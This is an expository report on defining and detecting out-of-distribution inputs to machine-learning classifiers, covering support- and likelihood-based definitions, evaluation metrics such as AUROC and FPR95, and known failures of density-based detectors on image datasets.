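# Definitions of out-of-distribution inputs and the limits on detecting them

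## What an outlier detector is given and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution detector is a procedure for deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model differs from the model's training data. Developers attach detectors to models whose mistakes can cause serious harm, such as those that read medical scans or steer cars, so that a person or a fallback system can take over when an input is unfamiliar. Statisticians have long studied related problems. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural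 Networks* (2016), which also proposed standard tasks and measures for the field.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs. For each photograph, it outputs a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog", which add up to one. This design assumes that there are no other classes, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If a user submits a picture of an airplane, neither label is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the classifier may still label the airplane with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. An outlier detector should flag the airplane before anyone acts on the label.

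### Distributions, densities and supports

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to sets of possible inputs. Let P, the in-distribution, be the distribution that produced the training inputs. For the classifier above, P describes the photographs that the developer's collection method tends to yield, which often show common breeds, seldom show rare breeds, and never or almost never show airplanes. Let Q, the outlier distribution, be the distribution that produces the inputs a detector should flag. Q might cover photographs of airplanes, or everything else that people upload by mistake. The developer usually does not know Q.

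If inputs are discrete, p(x) is the probability of the input x under P. If they are continuous, any single point typically has probability zero, so p(x) is instead a density, the probability per unit of volume at x. A density can exceed one. For example, the uniform distribution between 0 and 0.5 has density 2 throughout that interval. Detection researchers call both quantities the likelihood of x, although statisticians use that word for a function of a model's parameters with the data held fixed (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021, *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*). q(x) is defined the same way for Q.

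The support of P is the smallest closed set that holds all of its probability. Roughly, it is the region where P can produce inputs, and it may be far larger than the region where inputs usually fall. Ruff and colleagues give the standard bell curve as an example. Its support is the whole real line, yet about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The number 10 is inside that support, although the density there is below 10⁻²².

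Once the model is in use, each input comes from Q with probability π, the outlier share, and from P otherwise, so the inputs follow the mixture distribution (1−π)P + πQ. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) takes this formula from a 1964 model of contaminated data by the statistician Peter Huber, and *Medix* (2025) uses it too. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same mixture in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and stress that nobody knows π in advance.

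### Training data from P, verdicts on single inputs

The developer typically has samples from P and none from Q. Ruff and colleagues observe that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few that do seldom cover every way an input can be abnormal. The usual approach is therefore to learn what normal inputs look like and flag inputs that differ from them.

A detector must also judge each input on its own, because the question is whether that input should go through the classifier. Zhang and colleagues write the task as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that x came from P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q. Most tests of whether data fit a distribution pool many observations, as do the drift detectors that companies use to monitor deployed models. Even with pooling, drift detectors can be unreliable when batches are small.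 *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that one such detector, PSI, raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when batches held fewer than 200 samples.

A detector that judges each input separately cannot combine weak evidence from many inputs. Suppose P yields cats and dogs in equal numbers, and Q yields only dogs, photographed in the same way. The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more likely an input is under Q than under P, is 2 for any dog picture. One dog picture is therefore weak evidence that the source has changed from P to Q, but for 200 independent dog pictures in a row the ratios multiply to 2²⁰⁰, which leaves no reasonable doubt.

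### From a score to a verdict

Most detectors compute a numerical score for each input and compare it with a threshold. In this report, a higher score means a more outlying input, so the detector flags any input whose score reaches the threshold.

The classic example comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel, who used the largest of the classifier's class probabilities. This is called the maximum softmax probability, after the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. They found that it tends to be larger for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones, so one minus the maximum can serve as a score. A photograph that the classifier labels "cat" with probability 0.98 scores 0.02, and a picture with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.45. A threshold of 0.3 flags only the second picture. An airplane that the classifier labels "dog" with probability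 0.99 scores 0.01 and is not flagged. Many authors, including Fang and colleagues and Sun, Guo and Li (2021) in *ReAct*, instead give high scores to in-distribution inputs. Reversing the sign converts between the two conventions.

A detector can wrongly flag an in-distribution input or miss an outlier, so it is scored by two rates. The false alarm rate, a, is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of outliers that it flags. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. A developer can set a using only held-out samples from P, but needs samples from Q to measure the detection rate. Sun and colleagues describe the usual practice of choosing the threshold so that, say, 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, which makes a about 0.05.

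Suppose a detector with a false alarm rate of a = 0.05 and a detection rate of 0.8 is given 1,000 inputs, with an outlier share of π = 0.1.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outliers (from Q) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| In-distribution inputs (from P) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All inputs | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 alarms, 80 are true, or 64%. In general the share of true alarms is

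π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1−π) × a),

which is Bayes' rule, the formula that *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to the flagging of people. The outlier share has a large effect on the result. With the same detector and π = 0.01, the 1,000 inputs contain only 10 outliers. The detector catches 8 of them and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about 14% of alarms are true. Stefan Axelsson described this effect for computer intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. Hospital data give a sense of real values: in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), the share of alerts that were true ran from 0.25 for weak outliers to 0.66 for stronger ones.

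### AUROC and what it leaves out

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and they report the area under it, the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counted as half. Suppose two outliers score 0.45 and 0.02, and three in-distribution inputs score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. Of the six possible pairs, the outlier scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and an uninformative score gives 0.5, which is called chance.

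AUROC depends on P, Q and the score but not on π, as Fang and colleagues point out. This makes it convenient when π is unknown, but it also means that AUROC can look too favourable when outliers are rare, as *What Information Matters?* (2026) mentions.

A detector can also have a good average over thresholds but perform poorly at the threshold in use. Sun and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with pictures from the nature collection iNaturalist as outliers. An existing score, the energy score, had an AUROC of 0.90, but at the threshold that let 95% of ImageNet pictures pass, 56% of the outliers also passed. Their own method, which caps unusually large activations inside the network, raised the AUROC by only 0.06, to 0.96, but cut the share of outliers that passed to 20%, so the detection rate at a = 0.05 rose from 0.44 to 0.80. *OOD-RL-Bench*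 (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, adds delay as a consideration, since a detector may separate normal from abnormal moments well and still cross its alarm threshold too late.

The usual label for such single-threshold results, "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" or FPR95, has two incompatible meanings. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass when a = 0.05. In *What Information Matters?*, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detection rate is 0.95. The two figures describe different points on the curve, so a reader cannot compare them directly. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

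### New classes and changed appearance

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the task broadly as detecting test samples that come from a distribution different from the training distribution. Which distribution matters depends on the application. The survey distinguishes two kinds of change.

Semantic shift introduces new classes, as when the cat-and-dog classifier receives an airplane. Covariate shift changes how inputs look while the correct labels stay the same ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input feature). Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs that then receives drawings of dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

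Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the drawings and the night scenes. Lu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defines the task as finding samples outside the training categories, so these images don't count as outliers. *COOkeD* (2025) explicitly treats them as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle them. Yang and colleagues call the detection of new classes the mainstream of the field but allow exceptions, such as a medical classifier that may need to be conservative enough to reject anything unlike its training images. The disagreement is about what people want from the model, so measuring the inputs won't settle it. In terms of P and Q, airplanes and night scenes are two different choices of Q. Whoever sets the task has to specify the outlier family, which is the set of outlier distributions the detector must handle.

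Yang and colleagues formally define semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels. A shelter that photographs twice as many dogs as before would satisfy that definition, even though no new class has appeared. *COOkeD* also requires classes that were absent from training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls a change in class proportions alone label shift and treats it separately.

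### Rare draws from P

Some strange-looking inputs come from P itself. Ruff and colleagues take the distribution of cats as normal and compare a dog, which comes from a different distribution, with a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat and so an uncommon draw from the same distribution. They report that some authors call the dog an "anomaly" and the LaPerm an "outlier", then drop the distinction because essentially the same methods find both. Li and colleagues keep it, since an input from a low-density region of the training distribution does not necessarily mean that the distribution has shifted. From here on, "outlier" means a draw from Q, which excludes the LaPerm.

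This choice affects the error counts. If a detector flags the LaPerm, that counts as one of the 45 false alarms in the table above, even if the classifier would have mislabelled the animal and the developer is glad of the warning. The distinction also depends on where an input came from, and it may not be possible to tell this from the input alone. Sun and colleagues remark that if P and Q are the same distribution, no detector can do better than random guessing.

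### Four meanings of "differs"

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, find that definitions of "out-of-distribution" span a continuum of interpretations. Four of them are precise enough to analyse:

- An input is out-of-distribution if it lies outside the support of P.
- An input is out-of-distribution if its likelihood p(x) is below some chosen cutoff, as in *AP-OOD* (2026).
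- An input is out-of-distribution if it came from a distribution Q other than P, which is the survey definition.
- An input is out-of-distribution if the model in use misclassifies it, a criterion that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose as a replacement for the usual ones under the name "out-of-model-scope".

The LaPerm example shows that these definitions differ. The LaPerm lies inside the support of P, probably has a low likelihood, and was drawn from P. Some classifiers may label it correctly and others may not.

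### Notation

The letter α is confusing in this literature because papers use it for different quantities. In *VSCOUT* (2026) it is a false alarm rate, and Ruff and colleagues use it in nearly the same way, for the share of P that falls outside the region they count as normal. Fang and colleagues use it for the weight they give to errors on outliers, which replaces the unknown outlier share. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) it is the threshold. The notation below does not use α. The alternative names for the error rates apply when outliers are counted as the positives.

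| Notation | Meaning | Also known as |
|---|---|---|
| P, p(x) | Distribution of the training inputs; its density or probability at x | Normal or inlier distribution |
| Q, q(x) | Distribution of the inputs to flag; its density or probability at x | Out-distribution, anomaly distribution |
| π | Fraction of inputs met in use that come from Q | Contamination rate, base rate |
| a | Share of in-distribution inputs flagged | False positive rate, size, type I error rate |
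| Detection rate | Share of outliers flagged | True positive rate, power, recall |
| AUROC | Probability that a random outlier scores above a random in-distribution input, ties counted as half | AUC |
| q(x)/p(x) | How much more likely x is under Q than under P | Likelihood ratio |

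## Outliers as inputs outside the support

Under the first definition, an input x is an outlier if it lies outside supp(P), the support of the in-distribution P. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes such an input as one that P could never generate. An airplane is therefore an outlier for the cat-and-dog classifier if the developer's collection method could never have produced one.

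A point belongs to the support of P exactly when every ball around it has positive probability. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, the number 1.2 is an outlier because the interval from 1.1 to 1.3 has probability zero.

### Perfect detection with known P

Suppose the developer knows P exactly and P and Q have disjoint supports. A detector that flags every input outside supp(P) then makes no errors:

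- The support holds all the probability of P, so a draw from P falls outside it with probability zero. The false alarm rate is 0.
- A draw from Q falls inside supp(Q) with probability one. The two supports share no point, so the draw lies outside supp(P). The detection rate is 1.

Neither step uses the shape of Q. With P uniform between 0 and 1, the same detector catches outliers spread evenly between 2 and 3 and outliers that always equal 5. Zhang and colleagues state the result in terms of density. Because p(x) is zero on draws from Q and positive on draws from P, ranking inputs from low to high p(x) gives an AUROC of 1. This holds except on sets of probability zero, with p set to zero outside the support.

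*GradPCA* (2025) argues for the support definition because the best detector under that definition depends only on P. The best detector for deciding whether P or Q is the likelier source of x depends on Q as well, which the developer doesn't know. *GradPCA* also takes P to be the distribution of inputs that the model can classify correctly, which brings its definition close to model scope.

A continuous, invertible change of coordinates with a continuous inverse does not change whether a point lies outside the support, because it maps small neighbourhoods to small neighbourhoods and preserves their probability. If P is uniform between 1 and 10, taking base-10 logarithms turns its support into the interval from 0 to 1 and the outlier 20 into about 1.3, which is still outside. Density, however, can change under these maps. A map that merges points can move an outlier into the support. For example,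 squaring maps a support of 1 to 3 onto the range from 1 to 9, and maps the outlier −2 to 4, which is inside that range. Neural networks often merge inputs, so an outlier in pixel space can land inside the support of a network's features.

### Unlimited supports and noise

The definition gives no useful verdict when P has unlimited support, as the standard bell curve does. Not even 1,000,000 is then an outlier.

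Sensor noise can extend the support to every possible image. Suppose a camera adds Gaussian noise to each pixel independently, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The density of a noisy image is an average of Gaussian densities centred on the clean images. Each of these is positive everywhere, so the average is too, and every possible image is in the support. Rounding the pixels to 256 brightness levels doesn't change this, since each of the finitely many images still has positive probability. For one pixel to move from 0.2 to 0.8, the noise would have to reach 600 standard deviations, which has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰. That probability is still positive, so the resulting image is not an outlier under the support definition.

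If the noise could never exceed 0.001, the support would grow by only 0.001 in each pixel and the airplane would probably remain an outlier. Whether the airplane is an outlier therefore depends on the extreme tail of the noise, which engineers cannot measure.

Noise can cause the opposite problem when the training images are clean. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a thin curved surface in the space of all possible images. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) raises the question of whether points off this surface are clearly out-of-distribution, since minor noise is likely to push an image off it. If the support is exactly the surface, a slightly grainy photograph of a cat is an outlier just as a photograph of an airplane is.

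Zhang and colleagues give an example with a known density, using as P the distribution of Glow, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Glow transforms Gaussian noise through an invertible map, so its distribution has unlimited support, as the noise does. It therefore assigned positive density to every picture in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. None of the faces is an outlier under the support definition, yet a score based on the density separated them from samples from P with an AUROC of 0.96.

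### Single missing points

The support is closed by definition, so it includes its boundary and any isolated points missing from its interior. If P is uniform between 0 and 1 but excludes the exact value 0.5, the support is still the whole interval, because every neighbourhood of 0.5 has positive probability. The value 0.5 is therefore not an outlier under this definition, even though it is impossible under P.

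*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* uses a slightly different set, the points where p(x) is positive. Under this definition, setting p(0.5) to zero would make 0.5 an outlier. But changing a density at one point doesn't change any probabilities, so 0.5 could be an outlier or not, depending on which density is used for the same distribution. The closed support avoids this ambiguity.

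Using the closed support can make a detector miss outliers that another detector would catch. Suppose the outliers come from a broken sensor that always reports exactly 0.5. A support detector misses all of them, while a detector that flags only the value 0.5 catches them all and almost surely raises no false alarms. This is an exception to a proposition by Zhang and colleagues that overlapping supports rule out perfect detection. Their conclusion holds when both densities are positive throughout some shared region of positive volume, because flagging inputs there causes false alarms and accepting them misses outliers.

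### Whether two image collections are disjoint

Zhang and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, have disjoint supports, because they would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even in infinitely many samples. They add that nobody can test this assumption.

Let P be a distribution that never produces house numbers, and let P′ be a mixture that draws from P with probability 1−10⁻⁹ and from the house-number distribution Q otherwise. The support of P′ contains all of supp(Q), so every house number is an outlier under P but not under P′. A training set of 50,000 images drawn from P′ has only about a 0.005% chance of containing a house number, and without one it looks exactly like a training set from P. No procedure that sees only the images can therefore reliably tell which distribution they came from.

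In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) formally assume that the in-distribution P and the out-of-distribution Q have disjoint supports. An error-free detector then exists for every allowed pair P, Q, but they prove that samples from P alone are not always enough to find or approximate it.

### Estimating a region from samples

In practice the developer has to estimate the support from training points. Most methods look for a small region that holds a chosen share of the data, such as 95%, and flag everything outside it. Suppose a sensor has produced ten readings: 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0 and 9.0. A simple estimator works as follows:

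1. Choose the candidate regions. Here they are all single intervals.
2. Choose the share of readings that the region must hold. Here it is 90%, or nine of the ten.
3. List the shortest candidates. Nine consecutive readings fit in the interval from 1.0 to 3.0, which has length 2.0, or in the interval from 1.2 to 9.0, which has length 7.8.
4. Keep the shorter interval, from 1.0 to 3.0, and flag any new reading outside it.

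A new reading of 5.0 is flagged. It would pass if the interval had to hold all ten readings, because the interval would then run from 1.0 to 9.0. The result also depends on which regions are allowed. If the region can be a union of two intervals, the smallest one that holds all ten readings is the interval from 1.0 to 3.0 plus the single point 9.0, so 5.0 is flagged again.

Without restrictions on the candidate sets, the estimator would fail because it could choose just the ten readings, a set of length zero that holds 100% of the sample. A detector based on that set would flag essentially every new reading. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, therefore limit the class of candidate sets and let the sample share fall short of its target by a tolerance that depends on the sample size and the complexity of the class. For single intervals, a million readings and 95% confidence,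 their formula gives a tolerance of about 3.2 percentage points. An estimator aiming for 95% then returns an interval that truly holds at least 88.5% of P and is no longer than the shortest interval that truly holds 95%. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 11.5%, but the detection rate has no guaranteed minimum because it depends on where Q puts its outliers.

Two older methods apply the same idea in many dimensions. *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) fits the smallest sphere it can around the training data. The method penalizes training points outside the sphere but allows them, so one stray reading need not enlarge it. To get other shapes, the method fits the sphere after implicitly transforming the data with a kernel, a similarity function that the user chooses.

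*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) introduced the journal form of the one-class support vector machine, which learns a function that should be positive inside the region and negative outside. The function measures a new input's similarity to certain training points, adds up the similarities with learned weights, and subtracts a threshold. With a Gaussian kernel, each of these points contributes a bell-shaped bump, and the region is where the bumps add up to more than the threshold.

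### How density comes back in

Scott and Nowak define a minimum-volume set as the set of smallest volume that holds at least a share 1−a of P. If the set holds exactly that share, a is the false alarm rate. At a = 0, the minimum-volume set is the support, apart from differences of zero volume. For any larger a, it is essentially a density level set, the set of points where p(x) is above some cutoff.

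On the standard bell curve, the interval from −1.71 to 2.50 holds 95% of the probability and has length 4.21. The density is 0.093 at its left end and 0.018 at its right end. Trimming a little from the right and adding the same probability on the left shortens the interval, because the denser strip added is shorter than the one removed. This works until the densities at the two ends are equal, which happens at −1.96 and 1.96, where both densities are 0.058 and the length is 3.92. The same exchange works for any distribution with a density. Scott and Nowak state as a lemma that a minimum-volume set contains every point with density above some cutoff and no point with density below it.

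A minimum-volume set can include or exclude points whose density is exactly at the cutoff. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, every point in the support has the same density, so any subset of length 0.95 is a minimum-volume set for 95%. A detector built on one of these sets flags an arbitrary 5% of in-distribution inputs.

Replacing the support with a 95% set therefore changes the definition of an outlier. The 95% set excludes 10 for the bell curve and can exclude a LaPerm for the cat-and-dog photographs, although both lie inside the support. If P is known and the supports are disjoint, the 95% set still catches every outlier, since it can be chosen inside supp(P), but it also flags 5% of inputs drawn from P, while the support would flag none. Because "smallest" refers to volume, a change of coordinates can also change which inputs belong to the 95% set without changing which belong to the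 support.

The one-class support vector machine also estimates a density level set, despite the title of Schölkopf et al.'s paper, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. In *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, Vert and Vert (2006) proved that as the sample grows and the Gaussian kernel narrows at a suitable rate, the learned function converges to the density of P, rescaled and capped at a fixed level. Thresholding that function therefore estimates a level set of the density.

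The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Under a standard smoothness condition, halving the bound on the excess error takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 131,000 times as much in ten. These figures come from an upper bound, so the method may do better on particular data.

### Test images and the convex hull

Some authors describe the support as if it belonged to the training sample rather than to P. Valdenegro-Toro includes feature values "outside the training set" among out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) first requires the training density to be zero at the test inputs, then describes the support of a finite set of points as the range that the points cover. For a single sensor reading, that range runs from the smallest training value to the largest. In many dimensions,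 a natural counterpart is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with non-negative weights that add up to one. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images. They used the MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR and ImageNet, and varied the number of dimensions by cropping or shrinking the images. The share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and became negligible well before the images reached full size.

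They then repeated the measurement on features from ResNet18, an ImageNet-trained classifier that represents each image by 512 numbers. They kept only a few randomly chosen features, and the table gives the average share of test images inside the training hull.

| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

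Part of the reason is that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. The outermost 1% of the radius holds about 2% of the area of a two-dimensional disc. It holds all but about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume of a ball with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR image. A new draw is therefore very likely to lie further out than the training points in at least one direction.

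A detector that used the hull of the sample as its estimate of the support would therefore flag almost every ordinary test image. But if those images come from P, they lie inside supp(P) with probability one, whether or not they fall inside the hull.

The convex hull of a sample can differ greatly from the support. Let P be uniform on the curve forming the upper half of a circle of radius 1. The hull of a sample is a polygon with its corners on the curve, so a new draw from P lies outside it with probability one, even though every draw is in the support. The point halfway between the circle's centre and its top is 0.5 away from the support, but it is inside the hull of any large, well-spread sample. A detector that flags points outside the hull would therefore accept this outlier and flag new draws from P.

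Hull membership also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the angle along the half-circle replaces the two original coordinates, the curve becomes an interval, and a new draw falls between the smallest and largest of 999 sampled angles with probability 99.8%, although the support contains the same inputs as before. This helps to explain why the results of Balestriero and colleagues appear to conflict with those of Bonnasse-Gahot (2022). In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to find a low-dimensional description of a classifier's last hidden layer. Most test samples were inside the training hull in that description. Balestriero and colleagues had kept randomly chosen features without compressing them in this way. They had also warned that common methods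 for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions can make points appear to be inside a hull when they are not.

Being outside the hull is also a poor measure of how far an input is from the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images in its authors' earlier experiments fell outside the training hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". Balestriero and colleagues likewise reject hull membership as an indicator of how well a model performs on new data, because current models do well on test images that are almost all outside the hull.

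## Outliers as inputs of low likelihood

Under the second definition, an input x is an outlier if its likelihood p(x) is below a chosen cutoff λ. This definition can identify outliers even when P has unlimited support. For example, with λ = 0.058, it flags the outer 5% of the standard bell curve. Machine-learning researchers usually trace the rule to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which proposed a measure of an input's novelty and demonstrated it by monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

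The low-likelihood rule accepts a minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability under P. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many other regions hold the same share. A detector could flag the middle of the bell curve, from −0.063 to 0.063, and also have a 5% false alarm rate. The low-likelihood rule flags the tails instead because it defines the most normal inputs as those where the density is highest.

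### Density depends on the coordinates

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the coordinates measure volume differently. Let z = f(x) be a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The density of z at the point f(x) is

p(x) / |f′(x)|,

where |f′(x)| is the factor by which f stretches lengths near x. In several dimensions the factor applies to volumes, and it is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

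Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8, so the ranking of inputs by density doesn't change. The ranking can change when a conversion stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Suppose a sensor's readings are uniform between 1 and 10, with density 1/9. If an engineer records the squares of the readings, the density at a reading of x becomes 1/(18x), and a rule that flags the lowest densities with a false alarm rate of 5% flags readings above 9.55. If the engineer records logarithms, the density is lowest near 1, and the same rule flags readings below 1.45.

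Le Lan and Dinh remove the ranking by density using the cumulative distribution function of P, which maps each x to the probability that a draw from P is at most x. The map divides the density at x by its own slope there, which is also p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. On the standard bell curve, the value 0 has density 0.399 and the value 4 has density 0.00013. The map sends them to 0.5 and 0.99997, where both have density 1. For several dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh apply the same idea to one coordinate at a time, using the distribution of each coordinate given the earlier ones.

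They also prove that a suitable map can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. To give each x a chosen density s(x), the map stretches the space near x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), changing only one coordinate of the input. The proof requires s to be continuous and to stay above some positive number.

Fixing the distribution in advance does not help. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous, invertible map that swaps the densities of two chosen points and leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was:

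1. Transform P into a uniform distribution.
2. Rotate the points inside a small disc, by half a turn at the distance of the two chosen points from its centre and by less and less towards the edge. This swaps the two points and preserves areas, so the distribution stays uniform.
3. Reverse the first transformation.

A developer may therefore know that a network's features follow a standard Gaussian distribution without knowing whether a strange input's features will fall near the peak or in the tails.

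An example with coloured pixels shows how this can go wrong without any deliberate tampering. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, spread evenly over a cube of side 10 in red, green and blue values. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, each spread over a cube of side 1. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the black pixels occupy 1,000 times as much volume as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001, while the dark grey has a density of 0.0001. The density rule flags only the dark grey. (Le Lan and Dinh print the parameter for the white share as 1001⁻³, but the two densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

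From such cases they argue that density alone cannot define an outlier. Their premise is that, with unlimited data, a detector's result should not depend on an invertible change of coordinates, because the underlying object is the same. TransferLab's *perfect density models* reports that reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected Le Lan and Dinh's paper mainly because they disagreed with this premise. One can reasonably hold that coordinates carry information, since people choose decibels or brightness levels for a purpose. This view is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's recommendation that developers openly justify their choice of coordinates as prior knowledge.

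Such maps leave the support unchanged, so the problem affects only outliers that P could produce, as Zhang and colleagues note. Le Lan and Dinh assume a density that is positive everywhere, partly because deep generative models spread probability over the whole input space.

Discrete inputs have probabilities instead of densities, and relabelling the inputs one-to-one doesn't change their probabilities, but the choice of categories still matters. If a catalogue of cats gives "tabby" probability 0.2 and "calico" 0.1, splitting "tabby" into four equally common colours gives each colour 0.05, and every tabby becomes less likely than a calico. Le Lan and Dinh mention the way language models divide text into tokens as a similar arbitrary choice.

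### Outliers near the peak

Even in fixed coordinates and with p known exactly, outliers can have higher likelihoods than ordinary inputs. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, take P to be the standard bell curve, N(0,1), and Q to be a narrower one with the same centre, N(0,ε²). The log-likelihood under P is

log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2.

The average of x² is 1 under P and ε² under Q, so the average log-likelihoods are

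- −½ log 2π − ½ for inputs from P;
- −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for outliers from Q.

Zhang and Wischik print the first term with a plus sign, but it should be a minus. The term is the same in both lines, so the error doesn't affect the comparison. For ε = 0.1, the averages are −1.42 for P and −0.92 for Q.

A detector that flags low densities does much worse than chance here. Its AUROC is 0.063, and at a false alarm rate of 5% it catches essentially no outliers. Flagging inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 would catch 95% of them, at a false alarm rate of 16%. But that rule would miss outliers around 10, which the density detector catches easily.

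### House numbers and CIFAR-10

Researchers expected this problem to be less serious for natural images, because a house number looks nothing like a frog or a truck. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested that expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), using generative models, which learn an estimate of p(x) from training images. They trained one such model, Glow, separately on CIFAR-10, on the house numbers of SVHN, and on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

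The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers (SVHN) than to new CIFAR-10 images or even its own training images, which averaged 3.386 bits per dimension. The gap between the two test sets is 1.075 bits per dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in likelihood. A model trained on SVHN, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

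The same error also occurred in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a compressed code. Choi and Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 result for Glow in the same year.

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for the cause of the house numbers' high likelihood. Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of a term for the Gaussian noise that corresponds to the image and a term for how much the map stretches volume near the image. The volume term accounted for the high likelihood, so they trained a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every image, but house numbers still had the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference.

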